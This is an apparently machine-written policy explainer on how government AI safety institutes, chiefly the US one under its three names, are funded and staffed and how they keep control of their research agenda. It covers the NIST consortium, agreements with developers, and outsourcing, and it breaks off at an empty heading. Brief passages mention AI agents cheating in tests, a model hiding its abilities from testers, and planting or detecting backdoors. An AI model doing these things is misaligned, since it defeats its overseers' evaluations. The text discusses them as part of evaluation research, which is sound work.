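# Funding and Staffing a Government AI Safety Institute So That It Sets Its Own Research Agenda

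## What is a government AI safety institute, and what does it mean for one to set its own agenda?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, develops ways to measure the risks they pose and advises the government on the results. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and five other jurisdictions had followed with similar bodies by October 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three are technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

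An institute without regulatory powers cannot make a company hand over a model, fix it or hold back its release. It relies on developers voluntarily agreeing to give it access to their models for testing. The EU's AI Office, which acts as the EU's safety institute, is an exception because it can use legal powers under the AI Act (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Singapore instead gave the job to a university research centre.

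### What the institutes do

Most of the work centres on evaluations, alongside research, standards and international co-operation, according to Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. An evaluation is a structured test in which staff give a model a set of tasks, score what it does, and compare the score with those of other models or human experts. Testing a model before its developer releases it is called a pre-deployment evaluation, and it needs the developer's consent. Open-weight models are easier to access because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The US institute evaluated one of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce.

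Developing the measurements is a separate task. Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 chemistry questions right, or 70%. If the 200 questions represent a much larger pool of similar ones, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, and a rival that scores 74% may be no better. If only those 200 questions matter, that margin disappears. In its report AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should analyse results with an explicit statistical model, which forces them to decide whether their claim covers the larger pool or only the questions asked. The institute's staff have also written about cheating in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

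Advice to government includes routine work on procurement and standards. The US institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase. In February 2026 the institute also began an initiative on AI agents which, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security.

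The institutes also work with each other through an international network. Technical experts from nine countries and the EU arranged to hold its first meeting in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024. Before the meeting, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that the network's founding statement included no specific goals or mechanisms. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and it publishes lists of good practice and open questions in measurement.

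### One US institute, three names

President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Within days, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to support the department's duties under the order. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study emerging risks. NIST suited this work because it had long developed standards, but it is not a regulator, and the institute did not become one.

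The institute got its second name in June 2025, under President Trump, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a department statement that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. He had explained at an awards ceremony on 27 May that people want a place to ask whether a model is safe, and, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him, "we're not going to regulate it."

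Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the core mission continuing. The two statements of purpose partly support both views. The new one keeps model evaluation but drops the authentication of AI-generated content. It adds the assessment of foreign rivals' systems and a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

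The third name mostly reflects a change in terminology. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that in late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For now, the order defines the new term the same way the law already defines AI. By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still the same body, so "the US institute" refers to it under all three names.

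The mission text on the institute's website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is very nearly Lutnick's text of 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". It describes the institute as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and collaborative research. Six tasks follow:

- help to write guidelines and voluntary standards;
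- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess American and rival systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems;
- coordinate with other agencies, including the defence and energy departments, on evaluation methods;
- represent US interests abroad on regulation and standards.

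Nothing in this list forbids the institute from choosing its own questions, but "point of contact" describes a service to companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 analysis, notes that Congress has not written the institute's duties into law. A secretary of commerce rewrote them once with a press statement, and a later secretary could do the same.

### What control of an agenda consists of

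A research agenda is the list of questions an institute works on, with their order and the effort given to each. An institute sets its own agenda if it makes these choices itself, within limits set by government, and can pursue a question that no company or university has offered to take up. Ministers and legislatures can reasonably set such limits, for example by telling a public body to work on biosecurity and leave copyright alone. To pursue its own questions, the institute needs money it can direct, staff who can do the work, access to models and computing power, a mandate that covers the questions, and the right to publish what it finds.

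An invented case shows why it needs all of them. A developer is about to release a new model, and the institute wants to know whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning what a model adds beyond what the person already knows. One way to measure it is to recruit people with no lab training, give half of them the model and the other half only ordinary internet search, and have everyone attempt the same harmless stand-in laboratory tasks. The uplift is the difference in success between the two groups.

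The budget determines how large the trial can be, and halving it may make the result much less than half as informative. Suppose 20% of the group without the model succeed and 40% of the group with it. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 17 points, just small enough to suggest that the effect is real. With 20 people in each group, the margin is about 28 points, too large to tell whether the model had any effect.

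In the United States, an authorization is a law that lets a programme exist and may cap its spending, while an appropriation is the law that provides the money. An institute can therefore be authorized but receive little funding. If Congress doesn't pass a full budget in time, it passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies, mostly at last year's level. An institute that thinks of the pathogen trial in October may then have no money to start it. The same is true of an institute whose whole budget (about $15 million for the American one this year, according to Transformer) is already committed to other tasks.

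Running the trial also requires a biologist who knows which steps defeat beginners, a statistician, and engineers who can get the best performance out of the model. Budget offices count such staff in full-time equivalents. One full-time equivalent is one person's full working year, so two half-time biologists count as one. An institute that employs none of these people can still ask a partner to design the study, but the partner's staff will then choose the tasks, and that choice strongly affects the result. The trial will show no uplift if the tasks are so easy that everyone succeeds or so hard that everyone fails.

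The institute needs access to a version of the model with the safeguards off, enough computing power to run it many times, and enough weeks to test it. The public version may refuse to discuss pathogens at all, so a trial with it would measure the refusals rather than what the model could do if someone got around them. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set out a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance, and it uses a model's cyber capabilities to decide which models the framework covers. A month is long enough for many automated tests, but it seems too short to recruit novices, train them in basic safety and watch them work in a laboratory.

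An institute can also lose access to models for reasons that have nothing to do with it, as happened in the UK in 2026. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries a Bloomberg report, calls the UK's AI Security Institute the best-funded government agency of its kind. Even so, the Trump administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. The institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models after all, and was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But in remarks also reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister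 says*, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

The mandate is the easiest requirement to overlook because the invented question meets it. Under its mission text, the US institute must focus on "demonstrable risks", and the text lists biosecurity as one. A question about a risk not yet demonstrated, such as whether a model would hide its abilities from its testers, fits that mandate less well. Another agency may also make the decision that matters. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and NIST has only a consulting role in designing the process. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of a plan to move three of the institute's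 senior officials to the White House, which neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed. If that happens, the people who choose the research questions may be closer to power but have less freedom in what they choose.

Suppose, finally, that the trial runs and finds a large uplift. If the developer or a minister can keep the finding private, outside scientists cannot check it, other governments cannot act on it, and the institute's staff learn not to spend a year on questions whose answers may be withheld. The laboratory protocols should stay private, but the institute needs the right to decide, after a security review, to publish the finding itself. The US institute has only a weak hold on this right. Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, though its website does list a later assessment of a Chinese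 model. Losing this right arguably does less damage than losing any of the others, since a private briefing can still change a decision, but the public would have no way of knowing whether it had.

An institute could hold all five and still lack influence, because none of them guarantees that anyone acts on its findings. Transformer's complaint about the US institute is partly that, although it has strong technical staff, neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to them.

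### Convene, or be able to act alone

People who want the institute to succeed disagree about how much of this it has to own and how much it can borrow.

One view is that a small institute should bring outside experts together. Most people who understand advanced models work in companies and universities, and a small government office won't employ experts in every field where a model could do harm. Voluntary standards also work only if companies adopt them, and companies are more likely to adopt standards they helped write. The Department of Commerce took this approach from the start. It promised in its founding announcement to "leverage outside expertise", and NIST soon gathered a consortium of about 280 members to contribute work.

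The best recent evidence for convening is DualChem, a test of how much AI models help people with chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI built it with the US institute under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions and that Scale has run it on roughly 30 models, the best of which got about 67% right. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says that the government chose the subject and that Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. If he is right, an institute can set its own agenda with a few good people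 and a willing partner.

The other position is that an institute must be able to do the work without its partners, even if it usually works with them. Carson said in 2025 that lawmakers now had to give the institute "sufficient resources and authority", and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the US institute should be able to do what the British one does. Supporters of this position can point to DualChem, the first test from the institute's partnership with Scale. It appeared in October 2026, some twenty months after the two announced the partnership in February 2025, while a pre-deployment evaluation may have to finish in weeks. A second test might well go faster. Scale also sells testing services, so it has good reason to want this collaboration to succeed. There may be no volunteers for a study that might embarrass them or that earns them nothing. An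 institute without its own chemists would also struggle to tell a good chemistry test from a bad one.

The positions differ less than they seem to. A convener still needs enough staff to choose the question and judge the answer, and a self-reliant institute still depends on developers for access to their unreleased models. They disagree about whether the institute should design and run the tests itself. It can safely leave that work to partners if they will take on the most important questions, including unwelcome ones, and if its own staff can catch the partners' mistakes. If either condition fails, someone else is setting part of the institute's agenda.

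## How does the consortium work, and who decides what it studies?

The consortium is the largest pool of outside help available to the US institute. Its members are more than 280 companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies that have agreed to contribute work. The government writes the list of topics and has rewritten it to suit a new administration. Members affect which topics make progress because they volunteer their effort and can choose what to work on. Public documents describe the government's influence in some detail but contain almost nothing about the members' influence.

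### From "AI Safety Institute Consortium" to "NIST AI Consortium"

NIST called for volunteers in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. In the notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST said it wanted to "leverage the additional resources and capabilities" of members to meet the broad set of new priorities the order had given it. Money was short, and a group of senators did not ask for $10 million to help set up the institute until January 2024, according to VentureBeat.

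Any organisation could apply by letter, naming the expertise it would bring and any data, models or products. NIST planned to start once the letters covered every capability it needed. It took complete applications in the order they arrived instead of ranking them, which favours organisations whose staff follow the Federal Register. NIST had over 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On 8 February, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium with more than 200 members, about one for every three letters. Members included Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation (NIST, 2024).

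The consortium had more than 290 members by December 2024, when they first met in person. The public heard very little more until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping "safety", and invited new members. The group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", including wider use of American AI. In July NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, so they had presumably slowed considerably or stopped.

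### What a member signs

Every member signs the same cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* (section 3710a of title 15) lets the director of a federal laboratory sign CRADAs with companies, universities, non-profits, state and local governments and other federal agencies. NIST can offer a separate agreement to an organisation that cannot legally sign a CRADA.

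NIST expects each member to contribute expertise in at least one area from a list that runs from data documentation to psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. It also asks for models, data or products, for infrastructure to support projects, and for space to host researchers and meetings. The 2023 notice sets no minimum number of hours and mentions no membership fee. The contract could still include a fee, because the statute allows a laboratory to accept money from its partners.

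In return, NIST may provide staff time, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not pay its partners. A large company can cover a researcher's time from its ordinary budget, while a university group that depends on grants has to find another funder or do the work unpaid.

The statute also governs who owns the results. A laboratory can let partners keep their own employees' inventions, as long as the government gets a licence to use them. If a NIST employee makes the invention, the partner can have an exclusive licence in an agreed field, and if there are several partners, they share that right. These rules suit a new alloy or a vaccine better than a set of test questions, so the rules on confidentiality probably matter more for most of the consortium's work.

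NIST may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it gets from a partner. It can also withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner. A developer can therefore show NIST its internal records of misuse without worrying that a competitor will obtain them. But outside scientists can't fully check a conclusion based on records they aren't allowed to see.

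Since 2026, NIST has also restricted what members may say about the consortium. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, dated July 2026, contains a single approved paragraph that members can use to describe their part in it. NIST says they should make no other public statements about the consortium and warns of "appropriate action" if they do. They can repost NIST's announcements, and NIST asks them to submit drafts of op-eds for clearance. The restriction probably doesn't cover members' independent research, but a member who thought the consortium was neglecting a serious risk would find it hard to say so publicly.

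In 2023 NIST wrote that the consortium's work would "be open and transparent and provide a hub" for building a new measurement science. In its current invitation, NIST still promises the hub but has dropped the words "open and transparent", and only members receive the complete list of activities.

### What the working groups took on, and what came of it

The 2023 notice listed nine tasks. By December 2024 members were working in five areas, and in 2026 NIST organised the work into six task groups. The table below matches them by subject, but only approximately, because some groups span several of the original tasks.

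| Task in the 2023 notice | Nearest area, December 2024 | Nearest task group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and practices that could become industry standards | Generative AI risk management | Draft standards for testing; documentation cards |
| Benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm | Evaluations | Evaluation methods; chemical and biological security |
| Secure development of generative AI | Model safety and security | BENGAL, in part |
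| Testing environments | None by name | None by name |
| Red-teaming and privacy-preserving machine learning | Red-teaming | BENGAL, in part |
| Authenticating digital content | Synthetic content | None by name |
| Workforce skills | None by name | None by name |
| How people understand and use AI | None by name | Annotation of risks and impacts, in part |
| How the organisations that build and use AI depend on each other | None by name | None by name |

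Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. BENGAL is a project on language models with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Documentation cards are standard templates for describing a dataset, a model or a test. The group on draft standards writes "zero drafts", NIST's term for early texts that private standards bodies take over and finish.

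The best public evidence of what the original groups produced comes from the December 2024 meeting. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members presented findings on a template that organisations could use to voluntarily report how they manage the risks of generative AI. They also presented lessons on evaluating whether models help with chemical or biological misuse, covering capability assessment, threat modelling and test design. Another presentation assessed the difficulties of protecting models against deliberate misuse and proposed next steps.

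All of this is useful preparation, but it falls short of the benchmarks and testing environments in the 2023 notice, and NIST's account of the meeting mentions no test results for any named model. That account may understate the output. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The members may have done good work that outsiders haven't seen, and some of it may have gone into NIST guidelines without credit. Still, ten months of work by 290 organisations led mainly to templates, lessons and next steps, which is a modest result.

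NIST is "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, and its new job is to "share insights" on ways of measuring these risks. This could help someone plan a trial like the pathogen study in the previous section, but members could do everything NIST asks of the group without anyone running such a trial.

### Who writes the list

The original topics came largely from the White House. NIST described the project as serving the priorities and tasks in Biden's executive order, and the project's nine tasks closely followed the order's themes. Members had some say in how to pursue them. In slides for a workshop with prospective members, NIST said it planned to guide the first activities through working groups and asked the audience what those groups should be.

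The new administration changed the terms for members early in 2025. WIRED reported on the revised agreement in March, in an article that also ran in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The administration no longer asked members for skills in AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and the agreement no longer included developing tools to authenticate content and label synthetic material. The administration told members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

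Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a non-profit member of the consortium. She told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House", and she was not surprised that the plan had to change for the work to survive. Another researcher at a partner organisation objected strongly but asked WIRED not to name them for fear of reprisal. WIRED could not establish whether anyone in the White House had taken part in the rewriting, and was unsure how much the new wording would change most researchers' work.

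The link is clearer for the 2026 version. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to convene the consortium, and NIST (2026) cited the plan as its mandate when it announced the new scope. The agency now warns applicants that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". It has also cut its list of wanted expertise from 17 areas to 11, dropping safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, and adding security vulnerabilities.

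The authentication of digital content, a topic the administration had removed in 2025, was back a year later. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, lists it among 13 focus areas, with subjects such as farming, health care and secure data centres, although it isn't in the title of any of the six task groups. If NIST sets up groups for national security research, it alone will decide which members can join.

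Steering a consortium towards national priorities can be a reasonable limit on its agenda, but rewriting the tasks of individual working groups goes further. Some of the groups also mainly serve other bodies, which weakens the idea that the consortium gives the US institute its own agenda. The annotation group supports ARIA, which another part of NIST runs to assess the risks and impacts of AI, and BENGAL involves an intelligence agency.

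Members have formal ways to influence the agenda within this framework. The group on evaluation methods will identify and rank gaps in the science of testing, using input from different kinds of organisations and sectors. Those who take part in the group will help decide what counts as a gap.

### The case for volunteers

The consortium's supporters can point to its broad membership. A bank knows how criminals adapt to fraud controls, a union hears how monitoring software affects workers, and a university may have one of the few people who understand both chemistry and test design. A developer that proposed a test favouring its own model would also have to get it past its competitors, who are also members.

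Volunteers also save NIST money. If each of 280 members lent one person for one day a week, NIST would have the equivalent of 56 full-time staff without paying their salaries. It would still need its own staff to run the consortium. Members must name every participant in their agreement, even someone who helps informally, and a newcomer can't start until NIST has signed an amendment. Someone also has to check the volunteers' work for errors.

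Practical knowledge also matters in a field where a test can go out of date within months. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023) quoted Jacob Taylor, then a senior adviser at NIST, who wanted the institute to be "highly interactive because the technology is emerging so quickly". Engineers who run a model every day know which safeguards users get around and which measurements are too slow to be worth making.

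The best argument is probably that companies more readily adopt standards they helped to write. A company that has worked on a reporting template, for instance, has already checked that it has the records to fill it in. Members value this influence. When the Federation of American Scientists joined, it announced that it was proud to "help shape frameworks" for AI safety (FAS, 2024). Critics worry that companies selling AI models get the same opportunity.

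### How volunteers can tilt an agenda in good faith

Members can pull the research agenda away from NIST's priorities without any of them behaving badly. For example, NIST might want answers to two questions. The first is how to describe a dataset in a standard format, which 60 members also want answered because it would save them work with customers. The second, which NIST considers more urgent, is how long the safeguards on commercial models hold out against a patient attacker. Only four companies have the records to answer that, and each would have to explain a bad result to its customers. The dataset question would get 60 volunteers and a finished template within the year, while the safeguards question would get only a discussion paper, even though NIST's ranking of the two hadn't changed.

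The data that members choose to share can have a similar effect. Say a developer has records of 1,000 attempts to misuse its model, and the safeguards failed in 50 of them, or 5%. Its lawyers reasonably withhold 40 of the failures because they involve customers or legal disputes. The consortium then receives 960 records with 10 failures and measures a failure rate of about 1%, and NIST may never learn that the sample is skewed.

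Members also have a reason to free-ride, because anyone can use a finished public standard, whether or not they helped produce it. Those who contribute anyway tend to have a lot to gain from a particular result or staff to spare, and large companies often have both. A member that dislikes a group's direction can send fewer people or stop coming. NIST needs its members' goodwill, so it may avoid a divisive topic before anyone objects.

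These arguments about incentives remain untested for this consortium. Without records of meetings or contributions, outsiders can't tell who did the work, who held data back or who left. The membership figures give little evidence of departures. NIST gave the total as more than 290 in December 2024 and more than 280 in May 2026, but both numbers are rounded, and the agency was still using "290+" in March 2026.

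The choice of topics is mixed evidence of industry influence. Two of the six current groups work on documentation templates and draft standards, which many companies would find useful, but NIST would have good reasons to want both even if industry had no influence. The group on chemical and biological security is harder to explain that way, since it deals with a risk that developers may not want to publicise. Pressure from the White House is better documented than pressure from the companies. It shows in the rewritten tasks, the narrower list of expertise and the limits on what members can say.

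NIST also keeps its most sensitive testing outside the consortium. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed separate memoranda of understanding with three leading AI developers. Such agreements give the institute access to models before and after release, let it share results confidentially, and waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. Organisations such as the non-profit evaluator METR, the research organisation RAND and Scale AI have their own agreements, which can cover private benchmarks and proprietary data. One of these agreements led to the DualChem test.

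If the consortium's members avoid an awkward question, this arrangement still lets the institute ask a developer directly or, if it has the staff, test the model itself.

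## Which work needs the institute's own staff, and which can others do?

The US institute needs its own staff, or close partners in government, for tests that involve weapons knowledge, classified information or unreleased models, and for comparisons between competing developers. It also needs them for urgent work, because building a good test usually takes longer than a developer will wait. Companies, universities and private evaluators can do much of the rest, including general capability tests and long-term research. But the institute keeps control of its agenda only if it chooses the questions and developers can't cancel the testing.

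### Work that is hard to share

A test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge. To score a model's advice on making a nerve agent, testers need the right answers, and a good test concentrates on the steps where beginners usually fail. Sharing such a test across the consortium would be risky because every extra person who sees it makes a leak more likely. The same is true of tests that involve nuclear materials or software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

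Classified information narrows the group further, because only people with a security clearance can see it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a much larger budget for the US institute, gives the example of AI systems that the government already runs on classified networks. Policymakers want to know whether attackers could exploit weaknesses in these systems, but the think tank says nobody has the resources to find out. Most consortium members couldn't help, because they don't have access to the networks.

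A developer that lends the institute an unreleased model doesn't want its competitors to learn what the model can do, and several of those competitors belong to the consortium. This is one reason the institute tests such models under its separate agreements with developers.

Developers have a conflict of interest when they help write tests that compare their models. Suppose three developers help write a coding test, and one knows that its model is weak in older programming languages. It may sincerely argue that those languages no longer matter, and if the others agree, its model will rank higher. Developers who have seen the questions can also train their models on them, and the test then measures memory as well as skill.

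NIST has found a partial solution. In July 2026 another of its divisions launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST describes as a sequestered testbed, meaning it keeps the test data away from developers. Every model gets the same data and scoring, and NIST publishes the results, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). This lets developers take part in a comparison without running it. However, the first three tasks cover only image analysis, and a developer that expects to do badly doesn't have to enter.

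The institute can turn to other agencies for help testing AI for weapons risks. On 20 November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the defence, energy and homeland security departments, ten of the energy department's national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming together. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

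Borrowing experts makes sense here. The institute could hardly recruit a team of nuclear specialists for an occasional test, and the national laboratories already employ them. But members lend their own people and equipment, and can presumably take them back when they have urgent work. As chair, the institute can suggest a question but can't make a laboratory prioritize it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* offers the alternative of a larger institute with its own specialists and high-security computing facilities.

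### Why the test has to exist before the model arrives

Staff who build a test have to write the tasks, get human experts to attempt them for comparison, and check that the scoring works. Once the model arrives, testers have to experiment with the software and instructions around it to find the combination that works best, because its performance depends heavily on both. The Institute for Progress adds that they must then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning. This can show that the model reached the right answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty.

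Suppose building a test takes six months and running it takes three weeks. If the test is ready, the institute can finish within the 30 days of early access that developers may offer under the June 2026 executive order. If its staff start building the test only when the model arrives, they will finish almost six months after the 30 days end. Extra money won't help much then, since recruiting also takes months. So the institute has to pay for staff and methods before it knows which model it will use them to test.

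The Institute for Progress expects the heaviest costs to come early. It argues that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which frees the engineers who built them for other work. That seems optimistic, because a test stops being useful for ranking models once the best ones get nearly everything right, and AI agents have already made some older methods inadequate. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, explained why in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Testers used to check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example, but an agent can do that and still make a huge mistake on the way, so testers have to examine every step.

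Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is an example of what happens when a government isn't ready. The company did not release the model to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, it gave access to around 40 organisations, mostly so they could look for flaws in their own systems, and named only 12 of them.

Access within the US government was uneven. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, even though the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The US institute was reportedly testing the model too. But two days later, Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, had received only a briefing. The Treasury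 was still negotiating for access. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK institute.

The government also lacked a plan for using what it knew. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hurriedly set up a task force of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. The national cyber director, a White House official, joined the negotiations to give more civilian agencies access to Mythos.

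In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) cited a New York Times report that by May the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to design a way of vetting new models. She objected that the companies under review would help design the review. An official who needs a testing system quickly and has few experts of their own may have little choice but to ask those companies for help.

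The executive order followed on 2 June and told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities by 1 August, more than three months after Mythos appeared. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relied on existing appropriations and did not make clear which organisations should do some of the technical work or what resources they would have.

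The Institute for Progress argues from this episode that the US institute should be bigger, but the evidence only partly supports that. More staff could have prepared cyber tests and briefed other agencies earlier. They would not necessarily have got Mythos to CISA, because Anthropic decided who had access and the institute had no power to pass the model on. CISA had also lost more than a third of its own workforce, though Axios could not establish whether the turmoil there had slowed its efforts to get the model. The institute's tests also seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's later decision to restrict exports of Mythos.

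### What outsiders can take on

General capability tests are the easiest work to hand over, because developers already run them for their own purposes. These tests measure how well a model does mathematics, writes code or answers science questions. The Institute for Progress thinks industry does this testing so well that the safety institute should assign few people to it. It still recommends that the safety institute run and review some of the tests, as an independent check and because government sometimes needs a more precise answer than a company does.

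The institute's partnership with Scale AI, which later produced DualChem, began with this kind of work. Scale AI wrote in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that it would develop tests with the institute, possibly covering mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then have Scale test its model once and share the results with safety institutes in several countries. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities that probably couldn't keep up with demand.

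This gives the institute a say in the questions, but the developer chooses whether to share the results with it. The developer could therefore withhold bad scores, just as consortium members could when they choose which data to share. To find out about those scores, the institute would need a separate right to the results or the ability to repeat the test.

Universities are well placed to do slower research, such as learning to detect backdoors. These are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model to be triggered by a particular input. Nobody knows how to detect them reliably, and more researchers could work on the problem for a long time before the returns diminished. The Institute for Progress thinks much of this work can happen outside government. A university team can plant its own backdoors in an open-weight model and test ways of finding them, so it needs neither classified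 data nor a developer's permission.

A grant for such research doesn't by itself make the team independent, however. According to Hatheway, private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and academics often depend on companies for the computing they need. She thinks this dependence affects which questions they ask. If the institute pays a researcher's salary but a developer provides the computing, the developer still has some influence over the project. The grant should therefore cover computing too, even if that means fewer grants.

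Contracted laboratories fall between universities and government staff. The United States has federally funded research and development centers, which are usually run by universities or non-profits. A memo published with the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes that the Department of Defense use them to test models against the classified cyber benchmarks. The centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so developers can't influence them by offering or withdrawing business. According to the memo, the US institute probably could not do enough evaluations within 30 days on its present budget.

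Contracting the work out would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year, and even the lower figure is twice the institute's budget. The memo roughly estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations would take 20 to 30 staff-years, or about one staff-year each. To complete one in 30 days, about a dozen people would have to work on it at once. The arrangement would also do little for the institute's own agenda. The NSA and other agencies would set the benchmarks, the Department of Defense would assign the work, and a developer could refuse to take part because the framework is voluntary.

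Outsourcing also raises the question of who gets the money. On 14 December 2023, within weeks of the institute's founding, six leading members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the agency's plans to fund AI safety research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists signatories from both parties. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they worried the institute might pay outside organisations that would not make their research transparent.

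Techno Artists News' *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) named the RAND Corporation as the planned partner and said it had ties to technology billionaires and the AI industry. The lawmakers complained that NIST had not announced a competition for its planned grants. They also criticised the quality of research from outside AI safety groups and accused those groups of hiding behind secrecy. According to the report, NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. Its spokesperson did not say whether officials had told committee staff about a plan to work with RAND. By March 2026 RAND had an agreement with the institute, but that doesn't show that it ever received a grant.

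The lawmakers' concern was reasonable even if the RAND plan was still tentative. Few organisations know how to test advanced models, so an agency in a hurry will tend to turn to the ones it already knows. A competition gives others a chance and makes the agency explain its choice, but it can take months. The institute could reduce the delay by holding the competition and approving several contractors before it needs them. It would still need staff who could judge the applications and notice weak research.

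### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

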